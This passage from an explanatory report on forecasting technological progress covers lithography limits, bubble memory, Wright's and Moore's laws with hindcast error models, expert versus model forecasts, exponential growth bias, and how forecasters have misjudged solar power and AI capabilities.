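where λ is the wavelength, NA is the numerical aperture (a measure of how wide a cone of light the lens can use) and k₁ depends on the resist, the mask and the rest of the process. To turn this into a limit, a forecaster has to assume how far each of the three terms can go. The following are typical values for one of the first machines to print a wafer in steps, from the late 1970s, and for an advanced machine about 30 years later:

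| Term | Late 1970s | About 2010 | Contribution to finer features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wavelength, λ | 436 nanometres | 193 nanometres | 2.3 times |
| Numerical aperture, NA | 0.28 | 1.35 | 4.8 times |
| Process factor, k₁ | 0.8 | 0.28 | 2.9 times |
| Smallest feature, R | about 1,250 nanometres | about 40 nanometres | 31 times |

Shortening the wavelength is the most obvious way to print finer features, but it contributed least. The numerical aperture can't exceed 1 in air, so engineers put water between the lens and the silicon to raise it further. Chip makers also learned to print patterns finer than 40 nanometres by exposing the same layer more than once.

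Henderson (1994), in *Of Life Cycles Real and Imaginary*, used this history to criticise the idea that a technology's limits can be predicted from its internal structure. She attributed the long life of optical lithography largely to unforeseen changes in what users needed and in the components and other technologies it relied on.

In lithography, everyone was watching how fine a feature each technology could print. Herriott (1983), in *The Development of Device Lithography*, reported that electron beams and X-rays already did better than light on this measure, but that optical systems were still the only candidates for high-volume production. Electron beams were too slow because they draw a pattern piece by piece, while light prints a large area at once. But they were used to make the masks for optical lithography, so better electron beams also helped the technology they were supposed to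 replace.

Predicted limits were one reason for developing the rivals. De Liso discusses a "presumptive anomaly", in which people look for an alternative to a technology that works well and can still improve. The search can be sensible even if the predicted limit is wrong, because a replacement takes decades to develop and nobody knows in advance which limit will hold.

One replacement, extreme ultraviolet lithography, eventually arrived. It uses a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, which almost every material absorbs, so the machines need mirrors instead of lenses and must work in a vacuum. Its developers expected it to be ready for the generation of chips that went into production in 2007. Chip makers began using it in volume around 2019, but only for the finest layers, and they still print the others with longer wavelengths.

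### Bubble memory never caught up

Unlike extreme ultraviolet lithography, which was only late, magnetic bubble memory failed. Developed at Bell Labs in the late 1960s, it stored data as tiny magnetised spots in a thin film, and a rotating magnetic field moved the spots past a sensor. It had no moving parts and kept its data when the power was off, so by the mid-1970s many electronics companies were working on it, and some people expected it to replace both disks and memory chips.

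Magnetic bubble memory improved very quickly at first. Texas Instruments introduced a chip that held 92 kilobits in 1977, and Intel introduced one that held a megabit in 1979, an elevenfold increase in two years. If that rate had continued, a chip in 1983 would have held more than 100 megabits, but Intel's next generation held four megabits.

Bubble memory was too slow to serve as a computer's working memory. A bubble chip needed around 40 milliseconds to find a piece of data, while a semiconductor chip needed a fraction of a microsecond. Capacity per chip was less of a problem, because bubble chips held more than the semiconductor memory chips used in computers, the largest of which grew from 16 kilobits in 1976 to one megabit about ten years later.

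It was fast enough to replace a disk, but it was too expensive. In 1981 a 5.25-inch disk drive cost $2,000 and stored as much as 80 of Intel's one-megabit chips. To match the disk, each chip and its share of the supporting electronics would have had to cost $25, and Intel charged far more than that. By 1990 disk storage cost around $10 a megabyte, so the chip would have had to cost little more than a dollar.

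Texas Instruments and several other companies gave up on bubble memory in 1981, and Intel left the business later in the decade. For some years bubble memory kept a small market in equipment exposed to dust and vibration, such as machine tools. By Christensen's theory, this niche could have been the start of a disruption, but disks were improving too quickly for bubble memory to expand beyond it.

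### What each side is waiting for

The business strategy researchers Ron Adner and Rahul Kapoor proposed a way to tell such cases apart in *Innovation Ecosystems and the Pace of Substitution* (2016). A new technology usually depends on components, infrastructure or other products, and buyers get little from it until those exist. The old technology has supporting technologies too, and improvements in those can raise its performance even if its basic design stays the same. Adner and Kapoor predict how fast the new technology will replace the old one from how much of what the new one needs is still missing and how much the old one can still improve.

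A newcomer replaces the incumbent fastest when it is ready to use and the incumbent has little left to gain. Inkjet printers, for example, worked with the same computers and paper as dot-matrix printers. Adner and Kapoor call this rapid replacement "creative destruction", borrowing the economist Joseph Schumpeter's term. If the newcomer is ready but the incumbent can still improve a lot, the two share the market for a long time, as hybrid and petrol cars have done. Both get better, and customers benefit from the competition.

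A newcomer may also have to wait for other things it depends on, even when the incumbent has little room left to improve. High-definition television worked well in demonstrations long before broadcasters had the cameras, signals and programmes it needed. Sales of the old technology can stay high for years and then fall suddenly once the missing pieces arrive, a pattern Adner and Kapoor call the "illusion of resilience". Market share is especially misleading during the wait, because the incumbent keeps nearly all its customers without getting any better.

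Replacement is slowest when the new technology depends on equipment or advances that aren't yet in place and the established one can still improve a lot. Adner and Kapoor's examples include radio tags, which were supposed to replace bar codes in shops. The tags needed new readers and software throughout the supply chain, while better scanners and databases kept making bar codes more useful. In 2016 Adner and Kapoor also placed fully electric cars in this group, because the cars needed charging stations and better batteries while petrol engines were still improving. By 2024, according to the International Energy Agency, more than a fifth of new cars sold worldwide were electric, including plug-in hybrids. Batteries had become much cheaper and charging stations more common, so the classification was out of date within a few years.

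Adner and Kapoor tested the framework on lithography, using ten attempts between 1972 and 2009 to replace one kind of chip-printing equipment with another. Their predictions agreed well with how quickly each newcomer took over, if it did at all. For example, machines using light with a wavelength of 248 nanometres were available by the late 1980s but became standard only about ten years later. They needed new lasers and new resists, and better lenses and resists were meanwhile extending the life of the older machines, which used light of 365 nanometres.

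Ten cases from one industry are not many, and it is easier to see how much an incumbent could improve in hindsight. Even experts who knew optical lithography well wrongly expected it to stop at one micron. The framework does help with the more modest task of listing what a new technology still needs and checking whether anyone is working on it. For a steamer bound for Calcutta in 1860, the list would have included a more efficient engine and a canal, and the canal was already under construction.

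### The failures that histories leave out

The habit of studying winners also makes a fast start look more promising than it is. A technology that improved rapidly for two years and then disappeared, as bubble memory did, leaves a short series of price or performance data, or none, and people who collect long series tend to omit it. Most of the fast starts that people remember therefore belong to technologies that later succeeded.

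How much a fast start should raise the odds depends on how often failures had one too. Let p be the chance that a newcomer will overtake, before anyone looks at its rate of improvement. Let w be the share of eventual winners that improved quickly at first, and f the share of failures that did. For a newcomer with a fast start, the chance of overtaking becomes

p·w / (p·w + (1 − p)·f).

This example uses Sood and Tellis's one in three as the starting chance of overtaking and assumes that 90% of winners improved quickly at first. If 30% of failures also did, a fast start raises the chance from 33% to 60%. If 60% of failures did, it raises the chance only to 43%. For an invention still in the laboratory, whose starting chance is perhaps 10%, the same assumptions give 25% and 14%.

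Histories of famous technologies can provide a value for w but almost no information about f. A reader who knows only those histories may assume that f is close to zero, in which case a fast start would make success nearly certain. Sood and Tellis's data, which include failures, suggest that a fast start is some evidence of success, but weaker evidence than the famous cases suggest. The evidence is weaker still when it comes from only two or three products, as it did for bubble memory in 1979.

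Incumbents that held out are also a selected group. Optical lithography attracted attention because it outlived so many predictions of its end, and a technology replaced on schedule would not have drawn the same interest. The history of lithography therefore shows that experts can badly underestimate an incumbent, but it can't be used to estimate how often they do.

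## Can a technology's rate of improvement be forecast?

Forecasters can predict a technology's rate of improvement fairly well if it has already improved steadily for many years, although the range of likely outcomes becomes very wide after a decade or two. In tests on past data, assuming that the past rate will continue has worked about as well as the best-known alternative. In one comparison, such methods also did better than experts. The assumption is much riskier for a technology with only two or three products, as bubble memory had in 1979.

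### Moore's law and Wright's law

Gordon Moore, a co-founder of the chipmaker Intel, predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years, or grow by about 40% a year. Researchers later found similar trends in the costs of many other products. In its general form, Moore's law is the rule that a technology's cost falls by a roughly constant percentage each year:

C(t) = C₀ · exp(μ·t),

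where C₀ is the cost at the start, t is the number of years and μ is the trend, which is negative if the cost is falling. A μ of −0.10 means a fall of about 10% a year.

Wright's law is older. In 1936 Theodore Wright, who was studying aircraft manufacture, proposed that cost depends on how much an industry has produced so far. Cost falls by a roughly constant percentage with each doubling of cumulative production:

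C = C₀ · (X/X₀)^ω,

where X is cumulative production, X₀ is its starting value and ω is a negative number. Each doubling multiplies the cost by 2^ω. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, estimated ω at −0.38 for solar modules, so each doubling went with a fall in price of about 23%.

One law depends on time and the other on production, but they give the same forecast if cumulative production grows at a constant rate r. In that case X = X₀·exp(r·t), and Wright's law becomes

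C(t) = C₀ · exp(ω·r·t),

which is Moore's law with μ = ω·r. The cumulative production of solar modules grew at a continuous rate of about 32% a year. Multiplying 0.32 by −0.38 gives −0.12, and the price did fall by about 12% a year.

For most technologies, cumulative production grows quite smoothly even when yearly output doesn't, because one good or bad year changes the running total only a little. Lafond and colleagues derived a formula for this smoothing. If output grows by 10% a year on average, and its growth rate typically varies by 10 percentage points from year to year, the growth rate of cumulative production varies by only about 2 percentage points. Cumulative production then grows at a nearly constant rate, so cost data alone can't show whether costs depend on production or on time.

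The two laws give different forecasts when production growth changes. If the growth of solar's cumulative production slowed from 32% to 10% a year, the price would fall over the following ten years by about a third under Wright's law and by 70% under Moore's law. Way and colleagues point out that production growth does slow eventually, as the market fills up, but that production of improving technologies often grows exponentially for many decades first.

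### Testing forecasts on the past

A law can describe past costs well and still predict future ones badly. Researchers therefore test forecasting methods by hindcasting. They pick a past year, forecast later costs using only the data up to that year, and compare the forecasts with what happened. Repeating this for every possible starting year gives them many forecasts from one series of prices.

*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) used hindcasting to compare six proposed laws on 62 technologies. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. Farmer and Lafond developed a way to calculate how wrong a forecast is likely to be, which anyone relying on it also needs to know.

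They began with 66 technologies, including transistors, plastics, milk and beer. They dropped 13 that had not improved by a statistically significant amount, among them crude oil, maize and nuclear electricity. For the other 53, they assumed that the logarithm of cost follows a random walk with drift:

y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t),

where y is the logarithm of cost, μ is the drift, or trend, and n is a random shock whose typical size is K. Each year's cost starts from the previous year's actual cost. If a shortage makes solar modules 20% more expensive this year, the forecast for every later year also goes up by 20%. The more common method is to draw the best straight line through all the past data, in which case the forecaster expects the price to return to the line.

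Farmer and Lafond estimated the trend as the average yearly change over the last m years and extended it from the latest cost. This can go wrong because new shocks accumulate and because the estimated trend may differ from the true one. After τ years, the variance of the error (its average square) is

K² · (τ + τ²/m).

The shocks contribute τ, and the uncertain trend contributes τ²/m. Shocks partly cancel out over time, but a mistake in the trend repeats itself every year, so it eventually becomes the larger problem. The formula gives these typical errors, as multiples of K:

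| Years ahead | Trend estimated from 5 yearly changes | Trend estimated from 33 yearly changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 3.2 | 2.4 |
| 10 | 5.5 | 3.6 |
| 20 | 10.0 | 5.7 |

When a trend is estimated from only five yearly changes, random shocks and uncertainty about the trend contribute equally to the variance of a forecast five years ahead. Twenty years ahead, uncertainty about the trend contributes 80% of the variance.

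Many of the price series were short, so Farmer and Lafond used only five yearly changes for most of their tests. This gave them 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead. The errors grew with the length of the forecast much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted.

The likely reason is autocorrelation, meaning that a year of unusually fast cost declines tends to be followed by another. Farmer and Lafond therefore assumed that 63% of each year's shock carries over into the next. They chose that figure because it made the predicted errors match the real ones, so the match is partly a result of that choice. Still, the same figure worked for nearly all horizons from one to 20 years, which the choice did not guarantee. Direct estimates for individual technologies averaged only about 25%, but they came from very short series.

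Forecasts also improved when they used more past data, up to the 16 yearly changes that the main tests allowed. If rates of improvement changed often, the older data would have made the forecasts worse. This is some of the best evidence that a technology's rate of improvement tends to persist.

Technologies that improve faster are also less predictable. In the line that Farmer and Lafond fitted to their data, a technology that improves by 5% a year has typical yearly shocks of about 6%, and one that improves by 50% a year has shocks of about 40%. In a ten-year forecast based on five yearly changes and ignoring autocorrelation, the slower technology has roughly a two-in-three chance of becoming between 1.2 and 2.3 times cheaper. For the faster one, the equivalent range is about 17 to 1,300 times cheaper. A forecaster can be confident that the faster technology will improve enormously but have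 little idea of its eventual cost.

The main weakness of the test is how it selected technologies. Farmer and Lafond judged whether each technology was improving from its full record, including the years that the hindcasts treated as unknown. A forecaster in the 1970s could not have known that nuclear electricity would later fail that criterion. The results therefore apply to technologies that keep improving, and a newcomer may not be one of them. Including technologies that improved for a few years and then stalled would probably have made the errors larger and the forecasts too optimistic on average. Even without them, progress more than about 11 years ahead was slightly slower than forecast.

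The 6,391 forecasts also contain much less information than the same number of independent forecasts would, because they come from 53 technologies and many cover overlapping years. Farmer and Lafond allowed for this by running the same test on thousands of simulated data sets, but they could not correct for the choice of technologies, which depended on what price series earlier researchers had published. Many of the series are for chemicals and come from a single book published in 1972.

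### Solar power's chance of overtaking

The crossing formula gives a single date for solar modules to match the rival that Farmer and Lafond imagined, which cost a third as much in 2013 and had no trend. Their own method gives a probability for every date. After τ years, the expected gap between the logarithms of the two costs is

D = ln(rival's starting cost / solar's starting cost) + (μ of rival − μ of solar) · τ.

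Solar is expected to be the cheaper of the two once D is above zero. The probability that it actually is cheaper is

P = Φ(D/S),

where S is the typical error in the forecast of the gap and Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution, or bell curve, that lies below z. If the rival's price never changes, all the error comes from solar, and

S = K · √(A / (1 + θ²)), with A = −2θ + (1 + 2(m−1)θ/m + θ²) · (τ + τ²/m),

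where θ is the share of each shock that carries over into the next year.

For solar modules, the 33 yearly changes up to 2013 gave a trend of −0.10 and a K of 0.15, and θ is 0.63. Five years ahead, D is −1.10 + 0.50, or −0.60. A comes to 13.8 and S to 0.47, so D/S is −1.27, and about 10% of a bell curve lies below that value. The same calculation for other years gives these results, with prices per watt in 2013 dollars:

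| Year | Middle forecast for solar | 95% range | Chance that solar is cheaper than the rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | $0.50 | $0.20 to $1.25 | 10% |
| 2024 | $0.27 | $0.06 to $1.24 | 50% |
| 2026 | $0.22 | $0.04 to $1.21 | 59% |
| 2030 | $0.15 | $0.02 to $1.13 | 72% |

The crossing formula gives 2024, the year in which solar's chance of being cheaper than its rival reaches 50%. That chance is 10% for 2018 and 72% for 2030. If the rival's price fluctuated as much as solar's, the crossing date would be less certain, with chances of 18% for 2018 and 66% for 2030, but the chance for 2024 would still be 50%.

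Solar modules have since become cheaper than the middle forecast. The European prices of early 2026 mentioned earlier, $0.07 to $0.25 a watt, are roughly $0.05 to $0.18 in 2013 dollars, because American consumer prices have risen by about 40% since then. That is a fall of 11% to 19% a year from the 2013 price of $0.82. Both prices are within the 95% range, although the lower one is close to the bottom. Under the model, the chance of a price of $0.05 or less was only about 4%, and the chance of $0.18 or less was about 40%. The imaginary rival would still cost $0.27, so solar is now cheaper.

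This is a reasonably good result for a forecast 13 years ahead, but the check is rough. The forecast used average selling prices from market research firms, while the 2026 figures are for particular kinds of module in Europe. Prices can also fall below costs when factories produce more than they can sell. And a single outcome can't show whether 59% was the right probability, since solar would probably also have overtaken by now if the true chance had been 90%.

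### Does production make things cheaper?

Moore's law and Wright's law usually give the same forecasts, but they lead to opposite advice about whether to buy now. If production causes costs to fall, as in Wright's law, a government can make solar power cheaper by paying for more of it. If costs simply fall with time, as in Moore's law, a buyer does better to wait.

Lafond and colleagues compared Wright's law with Moore's law using 51 of Farmer and Lafond's 53 technologies. They gave Wright's law a large advantage by using actual later production in its forecasts, which a real forecaster would have to guess. Its forecasts were still only slightly better than those of Moore's law, mostly at the longest horizons, where there were few forecasts to compare. When one law was badly wrong about a technology, the other usually was too. Stephan Alberth (2008) had found Wright's law far better, but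 Lafond and colleagues' result agrees with that of Nagy and colleagues.

Two products in Lafond and colleagues' data show why it is hard to tell what makes costs fall. The costs of isopropyl alcohol and wind turbines both fell by about 4% a year, but cumulative production grew by about 2% a year for the alcohol and 36% for turbines. By Wright's law, each doubling of cumulative production therefore cut the cost of the alcohol by 69% and of turbines by only 5%. Makers of a common solvent probably did not learn so much more from experience than makers of turbines. A simpler explanation is that both costs were falling for other reasons. However, the two series cover only 9 and 19 years, and the researchers had to estimate earlier production.

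Lower costs can also lead to more production, because people buy more of a product when it gets cheaper. Research spending may lower costs and raise sales at the same time. Funk and Magee found that some technologies improve a great deal before anyone produces them commercially.

Way and colleagues use cumulative production as a stand-in for factors that lower costs directly, such as effort and research, because it is easier to measure. They tested Wright's law by hindcasting on solar power, wind power, batteries and electrolysers, which split water to make hydrogen. For solar, wind and batteries, most later costs were within the 95% forecast ranges. Forecasts for electrolysers were less accurate because the data series were short and erratic, but the ranges were correspondingly wide.

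These hindcasts also used the actual later production, and all four technologies had a clear record of getting cheaper. They therefore support forecasts of the form "if the world builds this much, the cost will probably be about this", but not forecasts of how much the world will build. Way and colleagues used such forecasts to argue that replacing fossil fuels quickly would save many trillions of dollars compared with keeping them. They reached broadly the same conclusion when they repeated the analysis with Moore's law, so it does not seem to depend on production causing costs to fall.

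Forecasters who use Wright's law also have to decide whose production to count. *The structure of technological learning* (2026) shows that electrolyser cost forecasts can differ substantially, even with the same percentage fall per doubling, depending on whether makers learn from other designs and regions. Suppose cost falls by 20% with each doubling of cumulative production, and one design accounts for 1% of everything the industry has built. If makers learn only from their own design, doubling its cumulative production cuts its cost by 20%. If they learn equally from all designs, the same extra production adds only 1% to the industry's total and cuts the cost by about 0.3%.

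How much costs fall with each doubling of cumulative output may change over time. *From Sputnik to Starship* (2026) applies Wright's law to space launches and predicts that the average cost of putting a kilogram into orbit will drop from about $3,800 to $1,600 by 2030 and $300 by 2040. Its central scenario assumes that the mass sent into orbit will keep growing by 13.3% a year, as it has since 2010. A statistical test suggests that costs began to fall faster with each doubling around 2010. A forecaster who used only the earlier record would have missed this change, and the paper's forecast for 2040 would be too low if the slower trend returned.

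### Models and experts

The usual alternative to extending a trend is expert elicitation, in which researchers ask specialists to estimate a future cost and give a range that probably contains it. Experts may know about a new factory or a laboratory result that hasn't yet affected prices. For a technology with no price history, they may be the only source. But *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts* (Savage, Davis and colleagues, 2021) reports that reviews of past forecasts find that many were inaccurate and that the true value fell outside the stated range too often. Forecasts can be too high or too low. Farmer and Lafond mention that forecasts of US nuclear costs were too low by a factor of about three for several decades.

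Meng, Way and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, made the first systematic comparison of the two approaches. They took six energy technologies for which experts had given forecasts, and used four models, some based on Moore's law and some on Wright's, to generate forecasts from the data available in various past years. They compared all the forecasts with actual costs in 2019, at most ten years after each forecast.

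The models' ranges, which were meant to contain the actual cost nine times in ten, contained it much more often than the experts' ranges did. *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, an account from CMCC, the Italian climate research centre where one of the researchers worked, adds that the models' middle forecasts were closer than the experts' to the average actual cost for five of the six technologies.

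Both approaches were also too pessimistic. Their middle forecasts were higher than the actual costs for five of the six technologies. Meng and colleagues think that policy and market forces had changed the whole energy sector in ways that past data did not reflect. But in Farmer and Lafond's broader sample, long-range forecasts were slightly too optimistic, so it would be a mistake to make every forecast more optimistic.

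Six technologies are a small sample, and these all belong to one sector in one decade. The same policies helped several of them at once, so they are not six independent tests. The researchers warn against concluding that models are better in most cases. The finding that experts give narrower ranges than models is probably more general, because it agrees with the reviews that Savage and colleagues describe. When Meng and colleagues used both approaches to forecast the costs of ten technologies in 2030, the experts again gave narrower ranges.

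Experts may be more useful if researchers ask them about a technology's design rather than its cost. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* (2026) describes a method in which experts rate how complex the design is and how much each installation needs customising. Researchers then look up how quickly costs have fallen for similar technologies. Solar modules, for example, are simple and standardised, while a nuclear plant is complex and often built to order. Sievert and colleagues, who developed the method in 2024, checked it on solar modules, onshore wind and mirror-based solar plants, and found an overlap of 83 to 100% between projected and actual costs. All three technologies' histories were already well known, so the method still needs a test on one whose future cost is unknown.

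### Estimating rates from patents

All these methods need a price history or at least an expert who knows the technology. In *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies*, Singh, Triulzi and Magee (2020) tried to use patents to estimate improvement rates for nearly all technologies. Earlier work had measured how fast performance improved in 30 technologies, but these accounted for less than 15% of American patents. Singh and colleagues sorted almost all American patents into 1,757 groups, each covering inventions that do the same job using the same scientific principles.

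Patents cite earlier patents, and a patent is central if it links many others in this citation network. An equation fitted to the 30 technologies with measured rates of improvement uses the average centrality of a group's patents to estimate the group's yearly rate. The number of patents in a group predicted its rate poorly.

Estimated rates of improvement range from 2% a year for mechanical hair removal and wrinkle treatment to 216% for a group of systems that exchange information over several channels, according to MIT News' *A comprehensive study of technological change*. More than 80% of the technology groups improve by less than 25% a year. Most of the groups that improve faster than computer chips consist of software and algorithms.

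The fastest estimates are also the hardest to check. Singh says researchers have rarely, if ever, measured long-term improvement in software, so these estimates extrapolate furthest from the data that support the equation. Firms also keep many software inventions secret or publish them without a patent. No group of technologies has an estimated rate of zero or less, although Way and colleagues find that most technologies have not become cheaper after inflation. Performance can improve while cost stays the same, which may explain part of the difference. But the equation may also be unable to identify technologies that aren't improving, because it was fitted to ones that were.

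The patent method uses no production data, so it avoids the question of whether production lowers costs. The researchers have founded a company, TechNext, to develop the method and have applied for a patent. Its estimates could help with a first sorting of many technologies, but an error in one could shift the predicted catch-up date by years. For example, if a newcomer is one third as good as an incumbent improving at 5% a year, an estimated rate of 25% a year implies that the newcomer will catch up in 5.5 years. If its true rate is 15%, it will need 11 years.

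## Why do people, experts included, misjudge fast improvement?

People who extend a growing series by eye nearly always guess too low, and experts have made similar errors about solar power and AI. But experts have also predicted progress that came years late or never came, such as cheap nuclear power. Misreading growth is only one cause of these errors. Forecasters also err when they judge a technology by the wrong measure, have an interest in the outcome, or assume that people will adopt it as soon as it works.

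### Extending a series by eye

In 1975 the psychologists Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed people a pollution index for five years, such as 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148. They asked what the index would be five years later if nothing stopped the growth. The index was multiplying by about 2.7 each year, so the answer was about 22,000. Ninety percent of the participants gave less than half the correct value, and often two thirds of a group gave less than a tenth of it. This tendency to extend a growing series in too straight a line is called exponential growth bias.

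Wagenaar and Sagaria described the answers with a simple model. If the series really grows by a factor of e^b each year, people act as if the factor were

α · e^(β·b),

where β is the share of the growth rate that they take into account and α reflects their general willingness to give large numbers. Timmers and Wagenaar, in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* (1977), put β in the earlier experiment at about 0.20 for most people who saw numbers and 0.04 for those who saw a graph. In the example, b is 1. With α also equal to 1, someone who saw the numbers would multiply by 1.22 each year instead of 2.72 and arrive at about 400. Someone who saw the graph would arrive at about 180.

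More data can make people's forecasts of fast growth worse. Wagenaar and Timmers, in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data* (1978), had 128 students extrapolate exponential series from three, five or seven points covering the same stretch. For the series that rose from 3 to 148, the correct answer was about 8,100. Curves fitted to the students' answers give about 780 for three points, 440 for five and 320 for seven. People seem to judge growth by the differences between neighbouring points, which shrink as the points get closer together. If the same applies to technology, someone who sees every new version may underestimate progress more than someone who looks only every few years.

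People predict falling series much more accurately than rising ones. Timmers and Wagenaar showed 35 students series that shrank by a constant percentage, and the best quarter predicted later values accurately. Their model predicts a typical answer about three times too high for a series that falls by 59% a year. The 1975 model with α equal to 1 predicts an answer about 37 times too low for a series that rises at the equivalent rate. So people may find it easier to extrapolate the falling price of a unit of computing than the rising amount of computing a dollar buys, although the two contain the same information.

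A logarithmic chart also helps, because it turns exponential growth into a straight line. In *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022) found that the 521 people they tested extended straight lines accurately. Both a logarithmic scale and mathematical knowledge reduced the bias. In *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, 122 people extended epidemic curves during the COVID-19 pandemic. They underestimated growth most on ordinary charts of an advanced epidemic, and were much more accurate on logarithmic ones.

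Teaching people about exponential growth has had mixed results. Wagenaar and Sagaria found that explaining it did not improve people's answers, but some later lessons did help, especially people with more mathematical education. *Misperception of Exponential Growth*, by Cordes, Foltice and Langer, reports that a calculator solves only part of the problem, because some people misunderstand what they should calculate. Its participants also strongly overestimated how accurate their answers were, so they would have had little reason to look for help.

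The bias also affects how people see the recent past. *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* reports on Americans who, in March 2020, guessed the number of coronavirus cases on each of the previous five days. Their guesses rose in almost a straight line. They guessed too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and underestimated the growth by 46%.

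Household finances provide some evidence too. *Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance* (Stango and Zinman, 2009) found that households with more of the bias borrowed more and saved less, even after allowing for many other differences. *Exponential-Growth Bias and Lifecycle Consumption* (Levy and Tasoff, 2015) found that such households also had lower net worth. These are correlations, but they fit the theory, since someone who underestimates compound interest will see less benefit in saving and less cost in debt.

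It is less clear how much the bias explains experts' errors about technology, since an analyst can calculate growth correctly with a spreadsheet. Participants in the experiments were also told to assume that growth would continue, whereas the growth of real technologies eventually slows. An expert whose forecast is too low may have done the calculation correctly but expected growth to slow too soon.

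### The International Energy Agency and solar power

The International Energy Agency, which advises governments, publishes a *World Energy Outlook* every year with scenarios that run decades ahead. Its main scenarios repeatedly had solar power growing much more slowly than it did:

| Edition | Solar capacity added per year in the main scenario | Capacity actually added |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | About 10 gigawatts on average up to 2030 | 17 gigawatts in 2010, about 75 in 2016 |
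| 2017 | A little over 70 gigawatts on average up to 2040 | Nearly 100 gigawatts in 2017 |
| 2023 | 500 gigawatts in 2030 | About 550 gigawatts in 2024 |

Each time, the world passed the scenario's figure within about a year. In the 2017 edition's scenario, future annual additions averaged about what developers had built in 2016. If additions are the same every year, total capacity grows in a straight line, so the scenario had the same shape as the guesses in Wagenaar's experiments. But the agency used a detailed model of the energy system rather than judging by eye, and the straight line came from the model's assumptions about costs and policies.

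The agency replies that its scenarios are not forecasts. The main one, now called the Stated Policies Scenario, describes what would follow from policies that governments have adopted or set out in detail. If governments later do more, additions can exceed the scenario without showing that it was wrong. This partly answers the criticism, because governments did strengthen support for solar power, above all in China. But the cost of solar power also fell several times faster than energy models had projected, so the projections were wrong about the technology as well as about policy.

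The agency also publishes five-year forecasts for renewable energy, to which this defence doesn't apply. It has recently had to correct them in both directions. In 2022 it raised its forecast by almost 30%, its largest increase up to then. In 2025 it lowered its forecast by 5%, mainly because of policy changes in the United States and China.

### Superforecasters and experts on AI

The best test of expert opinion on fast progress in AI is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts of world events) and experts on subjects such as AI, climate change and pandemics. They answered 172 questions and tried to change each other's minds. *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025) gives the results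 for the 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025.

Both groups underestimated AI. On average they gave these probabilities to what AI systems went on to achieve:

| AI result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
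| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

AI systems reached the gold-medal level in July 2025. These four surprises count as little more than one, because rapid progress in large language models was behind all of them. A pass-or-fail measure can also hide steady improvement. Counting only gold medals would have shown no progress before 2025, although Google DeepMind's systems had scored 28 points out of 42 in 2024, one point short of gold. Its new model scored 35 in 2025.

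Superforecasters expected less change than domain experts did, which made them less accurate on AI but more accurate on two climate technologies, where both groups were too optimistic. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, compared with median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

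Individual forecasters from either group failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumes nothing will change and one that extends the current trend. The rules had an advantage because many questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but it still did not beat extending the trend.

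More recent forecasts of AI benchmarks have been much better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* (2026) scores the predictions that 421 people made for the end of 2025:

| Measure | Figure given in the survey | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research tasks (a human expert baseline scores 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, real software problems | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
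| Cybench, cybersecurity competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics problems | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

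These forecasters were not typical, since most came through a newsletter and social media posts about AI, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Their forecasts were nearly right on two benchmarks, too low on two and too high on one. Others who expected fast progress also overestimated it on software. The scenario *AI 2027* predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%, according to AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*.

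The largest error was about revenue. Even people who expected faster progress in AI than almost anyone else underestimated how much customers would spend on it. Part of the error came from an old starting point, because the survey's figure for OpenAI dated from August 2024. By the end of that year, the three companies' combined revenue was running at about $6.4 billion. The rest came from underestimating growth. Many forecasters expected revenue to double or triple in a year, and tripling the correct starting figure would have given only $19.2 billion, but revenue rose nearly fivefold.

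Forecasts about mathematics were much too slow. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), which describes a series of monthly surveys, the median forecast of 339 experts was a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. There are seven of these famous problems, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for each. AIgazine's *LEAP experts forecast 18% of work hours AI-assisted by 2030* puts the panel's figure for 2030 at 20%.

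It took less than a year. Live Science's *'Predatory behavior'* reports that OpenAI's solution to one of the problems, about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, came on September 8, 2026. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's AI model Claude. Two independent groups confirmed the proof the next day, according to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*.

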